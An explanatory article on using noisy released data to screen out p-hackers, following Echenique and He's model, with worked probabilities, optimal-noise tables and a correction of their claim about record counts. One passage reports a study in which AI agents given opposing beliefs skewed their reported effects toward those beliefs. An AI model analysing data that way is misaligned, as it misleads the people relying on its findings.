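# Noisy holdout data as a defence against proposals fitted to the test

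## How a proposal can be fitted to a test, and where noise can be added

Noisy holdout data guard against false findings that come from searching a dataset. The data's owner keeps the original records, the raw data, private and publishes a copy with some entries randomly altered. Anyone may search this noisy copy for an explanation of some outcome, such as which gene variant causes a disease. The explanation is accepted only if it passes a test on the raw data. An explanation chosen only because it fitted the published copy is partly fitted to random errors that the raw data do not contain.

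Statistical agencies such as the US Census Bureau already add noise to the data they publish, to protect people's privacy. *Screening p-Hackers*, a working paper by the economists Federico Echenique and Kevin He (2021), proposes also using that noise to screen out p-hackers, researchers who try many analyses on the same data and report the one that comes out statistically significant. The working paper was first posted in March 2021 and revised more than once. The journal version, *Screening p-hackers* (Echenique and He, 2024), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 17 May 2024.

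### How searching defeats a test

A holdout is a set of data that its owner keeps back from whoever makes a proposal and later uses to test that proposal. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes how machine learning researchers usually split a dataset at random, build a predictor on one part and estimate its accuracy on the other, the holdout. The estimate is valid because the predictor does not depend on the holdout, so chance patterns in that sample did not influence the predictor.

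That independence rarely lasts. If someone tries many predictors on the same holdout and reports only the best, part of that predictor's score comes from luck, and it will do worse on fresh cases, which is called overfitting to the holdout. Dwork and colleagues trace a closely related problem to a simulation that Freedman published in 1983. The simulated outcome was unrelated to any of the variables, but Freedman selected the variables that happened to look significant, ran a regression on those alone, and got "significant" relationships.

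Suppose a dataset has 10 records, each with a yes/no outcome and 10,240 yes/no covariates, which are columns that somebody might propose as the cause. None of the covariates has anything to do with the outcome. Each one agrees with the outcome on a given record with probability 1/2, and on all ten with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. On average, then, 10 of the 10,240 covariates match the outcome perfectly, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000. If passing the test requires a perfect match, someone who picks a covariate before looking at the data will pass less than once in a thousand attempts, while someone who searches all the columns first will almost always find an irrelevant one that passes.

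More records help only if the number of columns stays fixed, because each extra record halves the number of chance matches and doubling the columns restores it. The number of candidates also grows quickly if a proposal can combine several columns. In the 2021 working paper, Echenique and He give an example with 20 records and 20 covariates, where the outcome depends on three of the covariates plus random error. There are 1,140 ways to choose three covariates out of 20. A regression passes the test if it explains more of the outcome than 95% of randomly chosen triplets would. Somebody who knows nothing and runs all 1,140 regressions has a better than 70% chance of finding a wrong triplet that passes.

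Echenique and He's model assumes that searching is free, which is now nearly true. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), AI agents fitted 100 different statistical models to a dataset and selected one to report. Each such analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

### The two proposers and the data owner

The theory has two kinds of proposer. The hacker has no prior knowledge of the cause and searches the data for whatever will pass the test. The informed proposer, whom Echenique and He call a "maven", knows enough to narrow the answer to a few candidates before he sees the data. In their genetic illustration, the covariates are gene variants and the outcome is a disease. The maven uses biological theory to narrow the candidates to two variants, the true cause and a red herring. Both look equally plausible to him, and only data can rule out the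 red herring.

The data owner wants true proposals adopted and false ones rejected, but it cannot change the test, charge a fee for submissions or punish a bad proposal afterwards. Echenique and He have in mind bodies like the Census Bureau or the genetic testing company 23andMe, which hold valuable data but have no say over journals or ministries. The owner can choose the noise level *q*, the probability that any one entry in the published columns is flipped from yes to no or from no to yes, and it announces *q* to everyone. At *q* = 0 the release is the raw data, and at *q* = 1/2 each entry in those columns is as random as a coin toss.

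Echenique and He argue that the owner cannot simply identify the experts and give the data only to them, because expertise depends on the question. A census can serve thousands of studies that nobody has thought of when it is released, and no examination could cover them all. Asking each proposer to justify his choice would not identify the experts either, since a hacker who has found a strong correlation can invent a plausible story for it.

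The two proposers differ in what they know, but not necessarily in how honest they are, although "hacker" suggests a cheat. Both may care about being right and about having their proposal adopted, and the main screening result in the PNAS article holds whatever weight each gives to these aims. A sincere beginner who has no theory and submits the best-fitting column does exactly what the hacker does.

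Confirmation bias is a different problem, which Echenique and He explicitly set aside. A biased researcher starts with a story and looks for analyses that support it. Miao and colleagues produced this behaviour in AI agents by giving them opposite beliefs about questions such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. The two camps analysed the same survey data, and the gap between their reported effects was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers randomly broke the link between immigration and attitudes in the data. Such an agent varies the sample, the controls and the method but keeps to one suspected cause. It does not choose among thousands of unrelated columns, so random errors in those columns are less useful against it. Physicists guard against this kind of bias with blind analysis,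 in which they settle their methods on deliberately perturbed data before looking at the real data. The 2016 commentary *Open research practices* recommends this to biomedical researchers.

### Why preregistration and stricter thresholds are not enough

The usual remedy for p-hacking is preregistration, in which researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan with a public registry before they see any results. This works well for an experiment whose data do not exist yet, but with a public dataset nobody can check whether the researcher had already opened the file. Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis*, describe the worst case, in which a researcher runs several analyses, keeps the ones with notable results and then posts a "preregistration" for those. In the small case above, the hacker would register one of his ten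 matching columns and then confirm it with a perfect score. The registration would even do some harm, because it would make the finding look more credible than it was.

Preregistration may still be useful for existing data. Baldwin and colleagues think that committing to a plan probably restrains researchers even when they know the dataset, and the 2025 article *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* also recommends it for data already collected. But it works on researchers who want to be restrained, and few have adopted it. The 2025 study *Transparency in epidemiological analyses of cohort data* examined articles based on a large Norwegian family cohort and found that only 3 (0.4%) reported preregistering any part of their analysis.

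A data owner who still controls access can enforce a stronger safeguard by releasing the data in two stages. In *Reducing bias in secondary data analysis*, Thibault, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) propose that the owner first release a random subset, say 1,000 of 10,000 participants. Researchers write their analysis script on the subset and register it before they receive the rest. When past applicants for a British cohort's data were surveyed about such a scheme, 103 answered (9% of those invited). Of these, 55% agreed that the cohort should run a study of it, and 26% said that a requirement of this kind would make them less willing to use the cohort's data. As described in the survey, a team could use the scheme only once per dataset, because afterwards it has seen all the data. The scheme also cannot be used for data that are already public.

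Stricter significance thresholds fail for the simpler reason that the hacker needs only one column that passes. A much-discussed 2017 proposal would lower the conventional threshold from 5% to 0.5%. With ten records, a column must match at least nine to pass at 5%, and about 110 of the 10,240 irrelevant columns would do so. At 0.5% it must match all ten, and about 10 columns still would. Crane (2017), in *Why “Redefining Statistical Significance” Will Not Improve Reproducibility*, similarly concluded that the proposal's benefits all but disappear once the analysis takes p-hacking into account.

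Statisticians can correct for multiple tests if they know how many were run. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. But nobody sees how many columns a hacker tried, and assuming the worst would penalise proposers who tried only a few. If the 5% threshold were divided by 10,240, even a perfect match would pass only in a dataset of at least 18 records. With ten records, no proposal could pass, including one from an informed proposer who had tested two columns.

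The protection from a noisy release does not depend on anyone's account of what he did before submitting, even if the hacker has studied the release for years. But the owner has to add the noise before first publishing the data, so the method is of no use for the many datasets that anyone can already download in full.

### Where the noise can go

Under Echenique and He's main scheme, the proposer sees data with added noise, and the test runs on the raw data. In effect, the whole raw dataset becomes the holdout. With an ordinary holdout, the owner withholds some records completely and publishes the others unchanged.

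In the small case, suppose the owner flips each entry of every column with probability 10% and leaves the outcomes alone. The hacker will still find about ten columns that match perfectly, because the entries are coin tosses and remain so after random flips. But a column that matches in the noisy release also matches in the raw data only if none of its ten entries was flipped, which has probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. The other 65% of the matches are baits, columns that fit the noisy release but would fail the test on the raw data. The hacker knows that most of his matches are baits but can't tell which, so his probability of passing falls from nearly 100% to about 35%.

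Suppose the informed proposer must choose between a true cause that matches the outcome in all ten raw records and a red herring unrelated to the outcome. In the noisy release, the true cause will match in about nine records and the red herring in about five. If he proposes whichever fits better and tosses a coin when they tie, he chooses wrongly about 2% of the time, compared with about 0.05% on the raw data. Noise in the data he sees can therefore mislead a sound proposer. Raising *q* makes the task harder for both proposers, and how much noise an owner should add depends on how common hackers are and how many records there are.

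The owner can also add noise to the test data. An owner may have to publish the data behind a decision, and whatever it publishes will help the next hacker. Echenique and He examine this situation in the working paper, where the test for a proposal submitted in February uses a fresh noisy release that comes out in March. The PNAS article only summarises that part. In this setting, the test can reject a sound proposer's correct choice. With 10% of the entries flipped and a perfect match required, the true cause in the small case would fail 65% of the time. A more lenient pass mark would reduce these false rejections but let more chance matches through.

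The owner can instead keep the test data secret and accurate, and add noise to the scores it reports. Dwork and colleagues designed their Thresholdout algorithm for this arrangement, in which an analyst may query the same holdout repeatedly. A sound proposer gets a noisy score and may not be able to tell whether a small improvement is real. Dwork and colleagues also have a different purpose from Echenique and He. They want to limit how much each answer reveals about the holdout, so that even a well-meaning analyst does not gradually fit his work to it. They use no bait and do not try to tell one kind of proposer from another.

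## The one-round game: why the hacker matches the noisy data, and how much noise is best

The best amount of noise depends on how the two proposers respond to it. Echenique and He work this out exactly for a simplified game in which the owner publishes one noisy release, one proposer submits one column, and the test runs on the raw data. This game was the main model in the working papers. In the PNAS article, it is a special case of a more general model in which the true cause may fit the outcome imperfectly. The special case makes the informed proposer's task easy, but it gives a short formula for the best noise level.

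### The rules

The dataset has *N* records, such as people. Each record has a yes/no outcome, with yes and no equally likely, and a yes/no value for every covariate. There are infinitely many covariates, one for each number between 0 and 1. This idealises a "wide" dataset, which has far more columns than records. However large *N* is, some irrelevant covariates match the outcome in every record by chance, so the hacker can always find one. His chance of picking the true cause by accident is zero.

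In every raw record, the true cause matches the yes-or-no outcome and the red herring has the opposite value. The other columns are coin tosses, independent of the outcome and of each other. The informed proposer knows which two columns are the candidates and thinks each is equally likely to be the cause. The hacker knows only that such a pair exists.

A red herring that always takes the opposite value to the outcome predicts it perfectly. But a policy that changed the red herring would achieve nothing, because in this model the true cause determines both the red herring and the outcome. Echenique and He chose this extreme because it is the easiest case for the informed proposer, who needs only one record of the raw data to tell his two candidates apart.

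The owner moves first and announces a noise level *q* between 0 and 1/2. The flips are independent and do not change the outcomes. The proposer is a hacker with probability *h* and an informed proposer with probability 1 − *h*, and the owner cannot tell which type the proposer is. The proposer studies the noisy release and submits one column. If the column equals the outcome in all *N* raw records, it passes and a policymaker adopts it.

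The owner gets 1 if the true cause passes, −1 if any other column passes and 0 if the proposal fails. The proposer gets *w* if he has named the true cause, which Echenique and He interpret as his reputation once the truth comes out. He gets a further 1 − *w* if his column passes. The hacker's *w* can be anything from 0 to 1, but the informed proposer's must be above 1/2, so that he cares more about being right than about being adopted. The 2021 version required more than 2/3. Since the owner cannot charge a fee, a proposer loses nothing if his proposal fails, so the hacker always submits something, however poor his chances.

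The owner can choose *q* without knowing what anyone will study. Echenique and He extend the game to a dataset with infinitely many outcomes, each with its own cause and red herring. One of these outcomes becomes relevant only after the release, and the best noise level is the same as in the original game.

### Why the hacker matches every noisy entry

The hacker does better to submit a column that matches the noisy data perfectly than one with a mismatch or two, even though he knows that many of the perfect matches are baits.

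Since the hacker has no chance of naming the true cause, he can only gain by passing the test. In the raw data, each entry in an irrelevant column is equally likely to match the outcome or not. It matches in the release if it matched in the raw data and the noise left it unchanged, which has probability (1 − *q*)/2, or if it did not match and the noise flipped it, which has probability *q*/2. An entry that matches in the release therefore matches in the raw data with probability 1 − *q*. By the same reasoning, an entry that does not match in the release matches in the raw data with probability *q*.

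A column with *k* matches and *N* − *k* mismatches in the release therefore passes with probability

(1 − q)^k · q^(N − k)

When *q* is below 1/2, replacing a mismatch with a match multiplies the pass probability by (1 − *q*)/*q*, which is more than 1. The hacker therefore does best with a perfect match, *k* = *N*, which passes with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. With ten records and 10% noise, a perfect match passes 35% of the time and a column with one mismatch only 3.9% of the time, so a hacker who avoided suspiciously good columns would cut his chances to a ninth. Studying the rest of the release doesn't help him, because the columns and the flips are all independent, so the other columns contain no information about which entries in this one the noise has changed.

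Matching the release is still best if the test is more lenient and a column needs only *t* matches in the raw data. An entry that matches the release also matches the raw data with probability 1 − *q*, and an entry that does not match the release matches the raw data with probability *q*. Changing a mismatch to a match raises that entry's probability and leaves the others alone, so it raises the chance of reaching *t* matches, whatever *t* is (first-order stochastic dominance). The hacker therefore does not need to know the pass mark.

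The hacker is indifferent between columns when *q* = 1/2. He is also indifferent when he cares only about the truth (*w* = 1), because every column is then worth nothing to him. Submitting a perfect match is still a best reply in both cases.

### How the informed proposer chooses

The informed proposer compares his two candidates, A and B. If A is the cause, each of A's matches is an entry that the noise left alone and each of B's matches is an entry that it flipped. If B is the cause, it is the other way round. Suppose A has *a* matches in the release and B has *b*. The odds that A is the cause are then

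((1 − q)/q)^(2(a − b)) to 1

So he should propose whichever candidate has more matches and toss a coin if they tie.

The informed proposer could also ignore what he knows and submit a perfect match, as the hacker does. But his better-fitting candidate is the true cause with probability at least 1/2, in which case he gets the full payoff of 1. A chance match can earn him at most 1 − *w*, which is less than 1/2 if *w* is above 1/2. The assumption about his motives is needed only to rule out this option, and only when noise is low. Once a chance match passes less than half the time, even an informed proposer who cares only about adoption does better with his own candidates.

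The true cause always passes the raw-data test and the red herring always fails it, so he passes exactly when he has chosen correctly. In the raw data, the true cause has *N* matches and the red herring has none. Every flip in either column reduces that lead by one. The two columns have 2*N* entries between them, so he chooses correctly if fewer than *N* entries flip, tosses a coin if exactly *N* flip and chooses wrongly if more than *N* flip. Writing Bin(2*N*, *q*) for the number of flips, which follows a binomial distribution, his pass probability is

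P[Bin(2N, q) < N] + ½ · P[Bin(2N, q) = N]

If the hacker tosses a coin after a tie, he is as likely to be wrong as if he ignored one of the 2*N* entries and followed the majority of the other 2*N* − 1. His probability of error is therefore the probability that *N* or more of those 2*N* − 1 entries flip.

### Why a little noise hurts only the hacker

To see how fast each pass probability falls as *q* rises, consider when one more flip would change the result. For the hacker, it does so only if the other *N* − 1 entries in his column have all survived, and any of the *N* entries could be the one that flips. His pass probability therefore has the slope

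−N · (1 − q)^(N − 1)

For the informed proposer, one more flip changes the result only if the other 2*N* − 2 entries are evenly divided, with *N* − 1 flipped and *N* − 1 intact. Counting the ways in which this can happen gives the slope

−N · C(2N − 1, N) · q^(N − 1) · (1 − q)^(N − 1)

where C(2*N* − 1, *N*) is the number of ways to choose *N* things out of 2*N* − 1.

At *q* = 0, the hacker's slope is −*N* and the informed proposer's is 0, provided there are at least two records. With ten records, when the noise rises from zero to 0.1%, the hacker loses about one percentage point and the informed proposer loses almost nothing. This is because a single flip in any of *N* places ruins the hacker's perfect match, while the informed proposer cannot go wrong until *N* entries have flipped, which is far less likely for small *q*. With only one record, a single flip produces a tie, so both slopes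 are −1 and noise helps only if hackers are in the majority.

Echenique and He illustrate this with *N* = 100 and *q* = 0.01. A column that matches the outcome in all 100 noisy entries also matches in the raw data with probability 0.99^100, or 36.6%, so 63.4% of the perfect matches are baits. For the red herring to match perfectly, all 100 of its entries would have to flip, and the probability of that is 1 in 10^200. Flips spread over both columns could also mislead the informed proposer, but this would take about 100 flips among 200 entries, and the expected number is two. The chance that he chooses wrongly is below 1 in 10^141.

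The noise damages the true cause as often as it damages any other column, and in this example the true cause has at least one wrong entry in 63.4% of releases. This doesn't matter to the informed proposer, because he only needs the true cause to fit better than one rival. The hacker chose his column for its perfect fit, which is partly due to the noise.

The informed proposer is this safe partly because the red herring is easy to rule out. With ten records and 10% noise, he goes wrong about four times in a million. In the small case discussed earlier, the red herring was unrelated to the outcome rather than opposed to it, and he went wrong about 2% of the time with the same noise.

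### The best noise level

The owner gains when an informed proposer passes and loses when a hacker does. Its expected payoff is

(1 − h) · (informed proposer's pass probability) − h · (1 − q)^N

Without noise both proposers always pass, and the payoff is 1 − 2*h*. It can never exceed 1 − *h*, which the owner would get if every informed proposer passed and every hacker failed. Combining the two slopes gives the slope of the payoff:

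N · (1 − q)^(N − 1) · [h − (1 − h) · C(2N − 1, N) · q^(N − 1)]

With two or more records, the expression in square brackets equals *h* at *q* = 0 and falls steadily as *q* rises. The payoff therefore increases up to the point where the brackets equal zero and decreases after it. Solving for that point gives the best noise level:

q = [h / ((1 − h) · C(2N − 1, N))]^(1/(N − 1))

This is the answer as long as it does not exceed 1/2, which is the case if

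h / (1 − h) ≤ C(2N − 1, N) / 2^(N − 1)

Otherwise the owner does best to set *q* = 1/2, which leaves the informed proposer to guess between his two candidates. For this to be the best choice, hackers must make up more than 60% of proposers when there are two records, and more than 99% when there are ten.

With ten records and a hacker share of 20%, *h*/(1 − *h*) is 1/4. According to *A001700 as a simple table*, from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, C(19, 10) is 92,378. The best noise level is therefore the ninth root of 1/369,512, or about 0.241, so the owner should flip nearly a quarter of all entries. The payoffs at this and other noise levels are as follows.

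| Noise level | Hacker passes | Informed proposer passes | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.600 |
| 0.05 | 59.9% | over 99.99% | 0.680 |
| 0.10 | 34.9% | over 99.99% | 0.730 |
| 0.20 | 10.7% | 99.8% | 0.777 |
| 0.241 | 6.4% | 99.3% | 0.782 |
| 0.30 | 2.8% | 96.7% | 0.768 |
| 0.40 | 0.6% | 81.4% | 0.650 |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 0.400 |

At the best noise level, the owner's payoff is 0.782, compared with 0.6 without noise and a ceiling of 0.8. Noise removes about 91% of the loss that hackers cause, but it also fails about one informed proposer in 150. Flipping only 10% of the entries achieves more than 70% of the gain and almost never misleads an informed proposer. Too much noise is worse than too little, since at *q* = 1/2 the owner's payoff is lower than if it had published the raw data.

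An owner will rarely know the share of hackers, but with ten records a rough guess is enough, because the formula takes a ninth root and the best noise level therefore changes slowly with the share. The best level is 0.168 if 1% of proposers are hackers, 0.220 if 10% are, and 0.281 if half are. At 1%, however, noise raises the payoff only from 0.980 to 0.988.

The best noise level depends just as little on how much the owner dislikes false findings. In the game, adopting a false cause does as much harm as adopting a true one does good. If the harm were ten times as great, the term *h*/(1 − *h*) in the formula would be multiplied by ten, and with ten records and 20% hackers the best noise level would rise only from 0.241 to 0.311.

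### Do more records call for less noise?

Echenique and He conclude from the formula that the owner should add more noise when there are more hackers and less when there are more records. The claim about hackers is correct, but a calculation from the formula shows that the claim about records, which is also in both working-paper versions, is wrong for many realistic hacker shares. The values of C(2*N* − 1, *N*) up to *N* = 20 are again those that OEIS lists.

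| Records (N) | C(2N − 1, N) | Best noise, 10% hackers | Best noise, 20% hackers | Best noise, 50% hackers | Owner's payoff, 20% hackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.037 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.616 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.316 | 0.656 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.172 | 0.211 | 0.298 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 0.220 | 0.241 | 0.281 | 0.782 |
| 20 | 68,923,264,410 | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0.269 | 0.799 |
| 100 | about 4.5 × 10^58 | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.256 | 0.800 |

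When half the proposers are hackers, the best noise level falls as records are added, but when only 20% are hackers, it triples as the number of records rises from two to twenty.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. In the 2023 version, Echenique and He note that both the base of the power, *h*/((1 − *h*) · C(2*N* − 1, *N*)), and its exponent, 1/(*N* − 1), get smaller as *N* grows, and they conclude that the power gets smaller too. But the base is normally below 1, and raising a number below 1 to a smaller exponent gives a larger result. For example, 0.25 to the power 1/2 is 0.5. The shrinking base therefore lowers the power while the shrinking exponent raises it, and either effect can be larger.

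Echenique and He also give a reason in words: with more records, the same noise creates more baits, so the owner can reduce it and give informed proposers more accurate data. But more records also make the same noise less harmful to informed proposers, since more entries must flip before the wrong candidate looks better. Whether this outweighs the noise's greater effectiveness against hackers depends on how much noise there already is.

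In the square brackets of the payoff's slope, *h* represents the benefit of a little more noise and (1 − *h*) · C(2*N* − 1, *N*) · *q*^(*N* − 1) represents the harm. An extra record leaves the benefit term unchanged and multiplies the harm term by *q* · 2(2*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1), which is close to 4*q* when there are many records. The owner should therefore respond to an extra record by adding noise if *q* is below about 1/4, because the harm term shrinks, and by removing some if *q* is above that, because the harm term grows.

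The best noise level therefore approaches 1/4 as *N* grows, for every hacker share. This also follows from the standard approximation in *The asymptotics of factorials, binomial coefficients and Catalan numbers*, which is C(2*n*, *n*) ≈ 4^*n*/√(π*n*) for large *n*. Since C(2*N* − 1, *N*) is half of C(2*N*, *N*), the (*N* − 1)th root of C(2*N* − 1, *N*) tends to 4. The same root of *h*/(1 − *h*) tends to 1, so *q* tends to 1/4.

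The claim that more records call for less noise holds for every number of records only if hackers make up more than 9/19 of proposers, or about 47%. If they make up 20%, the best noise level rises until there are about 54 records, where it reaches 0.252. It then falls back towards 0.25, a reduction of only about a quarter of a percentage point.

Following the claim would do some damage with a small dataset. Suppose an owner with 20% hackers uses the best noise level for two records, 0.083, and doesn't raise it for a dataset of 20. Hackers would pass 17.5% of the time instead of 0.3%, and the payoff would be 0.765 instead of 0.799. With 100 records, the same noise level would let hackers through less than once in 5,000 attempts, so correcting it would gain almost nothing.

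With enough records, any fixed noise level strictly between 0 and 1/2 works. As records accumulate, the hacker's pass probability goes to zero and the informed proposer's goes to one, so the owner's payoff approaches its ceiling of 1 − *h*. Echenique and He prove that the payoff reaches this limit under the best noise level, and point out that no other screening scheme, including an ordinary holdout, could do better in the limit. The mistake about the number of records does not affect that result. If the noise is very low, however, this can take many records. In their example with 100 records and 1% noise, hackers still pass more than a third of the time. With 20% hackers, the owner's payoff there would be 0.727, while the formula's noise level of 0.252 would bring it almost exactly to 0.8.

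### Noise and a stricter threshold

So far the owner has had to accept the policymaker's test. Echenique and He also consider an owner who chooses both the noise and the pass mark *t*. A column passes if it matches the outcome in at least *t* of the *N* raw records. The owner does best by requiring all *N* to match, and the best noise level is then the same as before.

The pass mark changes neither proposer's behaviour. By the dominance argument above, the hacker submits a perfect match whatever the pass mark is. The informed proposer still chooses between his two candidates. His column has *N* raw matches if he is right and none if he is wrong, so the pass mark doesn't affect whether he passes. Lowering it therefore helps only the hacker. This holds at every noise level, so an owner cannot make up for a lenient test by adding more noise.

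Noise is more useful against a hacker when the test's threshold is strict. With ten records and the best noise level of 0.241, he passes 6.4% of the time if the test requires all ten matches, 26.6% if it requires at least nine, and 55.4% if it requires at least eight. With 20% hackers, the owner's payoffs under these rules are 0.782, 0.741 and 0.684. Without noise, a strict threshold doesn't help against the hacker, because he can find a column that matches all ten raw records and pass every time under all three rules.

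Echenique and He connect this with the 2017 proposal by Benjamin and colleagues for a stricter significance threshold. Benjamin and colleagues wrote that a stricter threshold complements other remedies for p-hacking but does not substitute for them. This is literally true in the game, where the other remedy is noise.

The recommendation to make the test as strict as possible depends on the true cause fitting the raw data perfectly, so that a stricter test never hurts a sound proposer. Few real causes fit perfectly. If the true cause matched each of ten records with probability 95%, a test requiring a perfect match would reject it 40% of the time, even if the informed proposer knew for certain that it was the cause.

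## Does the result survive weaker assumptions? Further proofs, a simulation and a comparison with withholding records

Real causes rarely fit perfectly, so a usable test has to tolerate some mismatches, as the test in the PNAS article's main model does. Echenique and He let the true cause match the outcome in each raw record with probability *f*, which can be anything above 1/2. The red herring is unrelated to the outcome and matches about half the time. A column passes if it matches in at least a share *s* of the raw records, with *s* strictly between 1/2 and *f*. The informed proposer may put any weight on being right, including none.

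### An imperfect cause and a lenient test

The hacker's best strategy is still to submit a column that matches the noisy release perfectly. The informed proposer either submits whichever of his two candidates fits better or hacks too. Echenique and He prove that, for every noise level between 1 − *s* and 1/2, the owner's payoff approaches its ceiling of 1 − *h* as the number of records grows.

The proof works because, with many records, each column's share of matches is close to its expected value. The hacker's column matches the raw data in about 1 − *q* of the records. If *q* is above 1 − *s*, this share is below *s* and the column fails. In the noisy release, the true cause matches in about *f*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *f*)*q* of the records, which is more than 1/2, while the red herring matches in about 1/2. The informed proposer therefore picks the true cause, which passes because it matches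 the raw data in about *f* of the records, and *f* is above *s*.

Echenique and He illustrate this with 100 records, a true cause that matches 95% of the time, a test that requires a 90% match and a noise level of 0.15. A column that matches perfectly in the noisy release then has a 90% chance of being a bait. An informed proposer who submits his better-fitting candidate fails only about 1% of the time.

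Almost none of that 1% comes from the noise. A cause that matches 95% of the time will match fewer than 90 of 100 raw records in about 1.1% of datasets, and it then fails the test even if the owner adds no noise. The noise leads the informed proposer to the red herring less than once in a million attempts. The binomial distribution gives the results for other noise levels in the same example, here with 10% hackers and an informed proposer who keeps to his two candidates.

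| Noise level | Hacker passes | Informed proposer passes | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98.9% | 0.790 |
| 0.05 | 98.9% | 98.9% | 0.791 |
| 0.10 | 58.3% | 98.9% | 0.831 |
| 0.15 | 9.9% | 98.9% | 0.880 |
| 0.20 | 0.6% | 98.9% | 0.889 |
| 0.30 | under 0.01% | 98.4% | 0.886 |
| 0.40 | under 0.01% | 89% | 0.80 |

Flipping 5% of the entries achieves almost nothing here because the lenient test allows ten mismatches, so a proposal that matches the noisy release perfectly still passes if ten or fewer entries were flipped. If the test required all 100 matches, the same noise would cut the hacker's pass probability to 0.6%. When the noise is below 1 − *s*, adding records helps the hacker, whose pass probability rises towards 1.

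The finding that a little noise hurts only the hacker therefore depends on a test that requires a perfect match. If the test allows even one mismatch, a very small amount of noise does slightly more harm than good. A single flip can no longer make the hacker's column fail, but it can still change which of the informed proposer's candidates is chosen when their scores are close. With such a test, an owner has to add either a substantial amount of noise or none.

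### How many records the proof needs

The limit says nothing about any particular dataset, so Echenique and He also give a number of records that is enough for a given noise level to beat no noise. It is the largest of these three quantities:

ln(8/h) / [2(q + s − 1)²]

2 · ln(32/h) / [f(1 − q) + (1 − f)q − 1/2]²

ln(16/h) / [2(f − s)²]

With the example's figures and 10% hackers, they come to 877, 117 and 1,016 records after rounding up. The proof therefore guarantees that noise of 0.15 helps once there are at least 1,016 records.

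The first quantity ensures that the hacker usually fails, and the second ensures that the informed proposer usually picks the right candidate. The third ensures that the true cause usually passes the test. It sets the figure of 1,016 and does not contain *q*. That figure is a safe upper limit from the proof and is much more than the owner needs. In the table above, the same noise already raises the payoff from 0.790 to 0.880 with 100 records.

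Those payoffs assume that the informed proposer uses what he knows, but he may prefer to hack. Without noise, a column that matches perfectly by chance always passes, while the true cause fails about 1% of the time. An informed proposer who cared only about adoption would therefore ignore his theory and submit a chance match. With 100 records and noise of 0.15, a chance match passes only 10% of the time, so he does better with his own candidates. Noise can therefore also benefit the owner by giving informed proposers a reason to use their expertise.

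This incentive is weaker with few records. Suppose there are ten records, a column needs nine matches to pass, and the other figures stay the same. If the informed proposer's two candidates each match seven entries in the noisy release, either one has about a 43% probability of passing, compared with 54% for a chance match. He will submit the chance match if the weight he puts on being right is below about 0.19. Echenique and He show that the probability of this kind of hacking goes to zero as the number of records grows.

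### A red herring that the data cannot easily rule out

In the working papers, Echenique and He return to the simpler game, in which the true cause fits perfectly and the test requires a perfect match, and relax its other assumptions one at a time. They first replace the red herring that always contradicts the outcome with one unrelated to it.

A single flip can now mislead the informed proposer, but only if the red herring happens to match all but one of the raw records, which has probability *N*/2^*N*. In that case there are *N* + 1 entries where a flip would produce a tie: any of the true cause's *N* entries, or the red herring's one mismatch. He loses half of the ties. Near zero noise, the payoff from an informed proposer therefore has the slope

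−N(N + 1) / 2^(N + 1)

The hacker's pass probability still has the slope −*N*. Weighting the two by their shares of the proposers shows that a little noise helps the owner if

h > (N + 1) / (2^(N + 1) + N + 1)

With ten records, this requires more than 0.53% of proposers to be hackers. The minimum share rises to 8.6% with five records and 27% with two, so the condition is restrictive only for very small datasets.

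A little noise still helps, but the best amount is lower and achieves less. For ten records and 20% hackers, Echenique and He's payoff formula gives a best noise level of about 0.15 and a payoff of 0.727, compared with 0.241 and 0.782 with the easy red herring. The informed proposer chooses wrongly about 4% of the time at 0.15, and would do so 11% of the time at the old level of 0.241.

### A limited number of columns

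Echenique and He show that noise also helps when the number of columns is finite, provided there are enough of them and the share of hackers exceeds the same minimum as before. Their proof does not give the number of columns needed.

Their formula for the payoff without noise gives some idea. If there are *K* columns, the owner's expected payoff from a hacker is

2 · [1 − (1 − 2^(−N))^K] / (K · 2^(−N)) − 1

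In the small case of ten records and 10,240 columns, suppose one column is the true cause. The hacker finds it along with about ten irrelevant columns that also match perfectly, and he cannot tell them apart. He names the true cause about one time in ten, so the payoff from him is −0.80 instead of −1. With only 1,000 columns, there is on average about one irrelevant match, and the payoff is +0.28. Below about 1,600 columns, someone who knows nothing and searches the raw data does more good than harm, because the data alone are usually enough to identify the cause.

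This depends on the true cause being in the dataset and fitting perfectly. An imperfect cause might fit worse than the best irrelevant column, and the hacker would then miss it. But the calculation shows that searching is not harmful in itself, and becomes harmful when there are far more columns than the records can rule out.

### Records that depend on one another

So far the records have been independent, which is unrealistic for a series of annual figures or for people who influence each other. Echenique and He allow any pattern of dependence between the records, as long as every combination of values is possible. The true cause still equals the outcome, and the red herring is still the opposite of the outcome. The hacker still does best with a perfect match, the informed proposer's pass probability is the same as with independent records, and a small amount of noise still helps.

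However, noise gives weaker protection when records are dependent, because neighbouring records help the hacker work out which entries the owner has probably flipped. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the hacker's pass probability, averaged over the possible outcomes, is at least (1 − *q*)^*N*, its value for independent records, and it can be much higher.

Suppose there are ten annual records, each value repeats the previous year's with probability 90%, and the outcome was "yes" in all ten years. With 10% noise, a column that shows "yes" every year in the noisy release passes 96% of the time, compared with 35% if the years were independent. The column is a bait only if the noise turned at least one "no" in the raw data into "yes", and a lone "no" is unlikely in a persistent series because the value would have to change and then change back. Even with 24% noise, the hacker would pass 87% of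 the time. Echenique and He's result still holds here, but it guarantees only that some noise is better than none.

### Data that do not contain the cause

In the last of these extensions, the true cause may be missing from the dataset. With probability *β*, one of the informed proposer's two candidates is the cause, and otherwise both are red herrings that contradict the outcome. A proposer can now report that no column is the cause, which earns him his truth payoff *w* if he is right and leaves the owner with 0.

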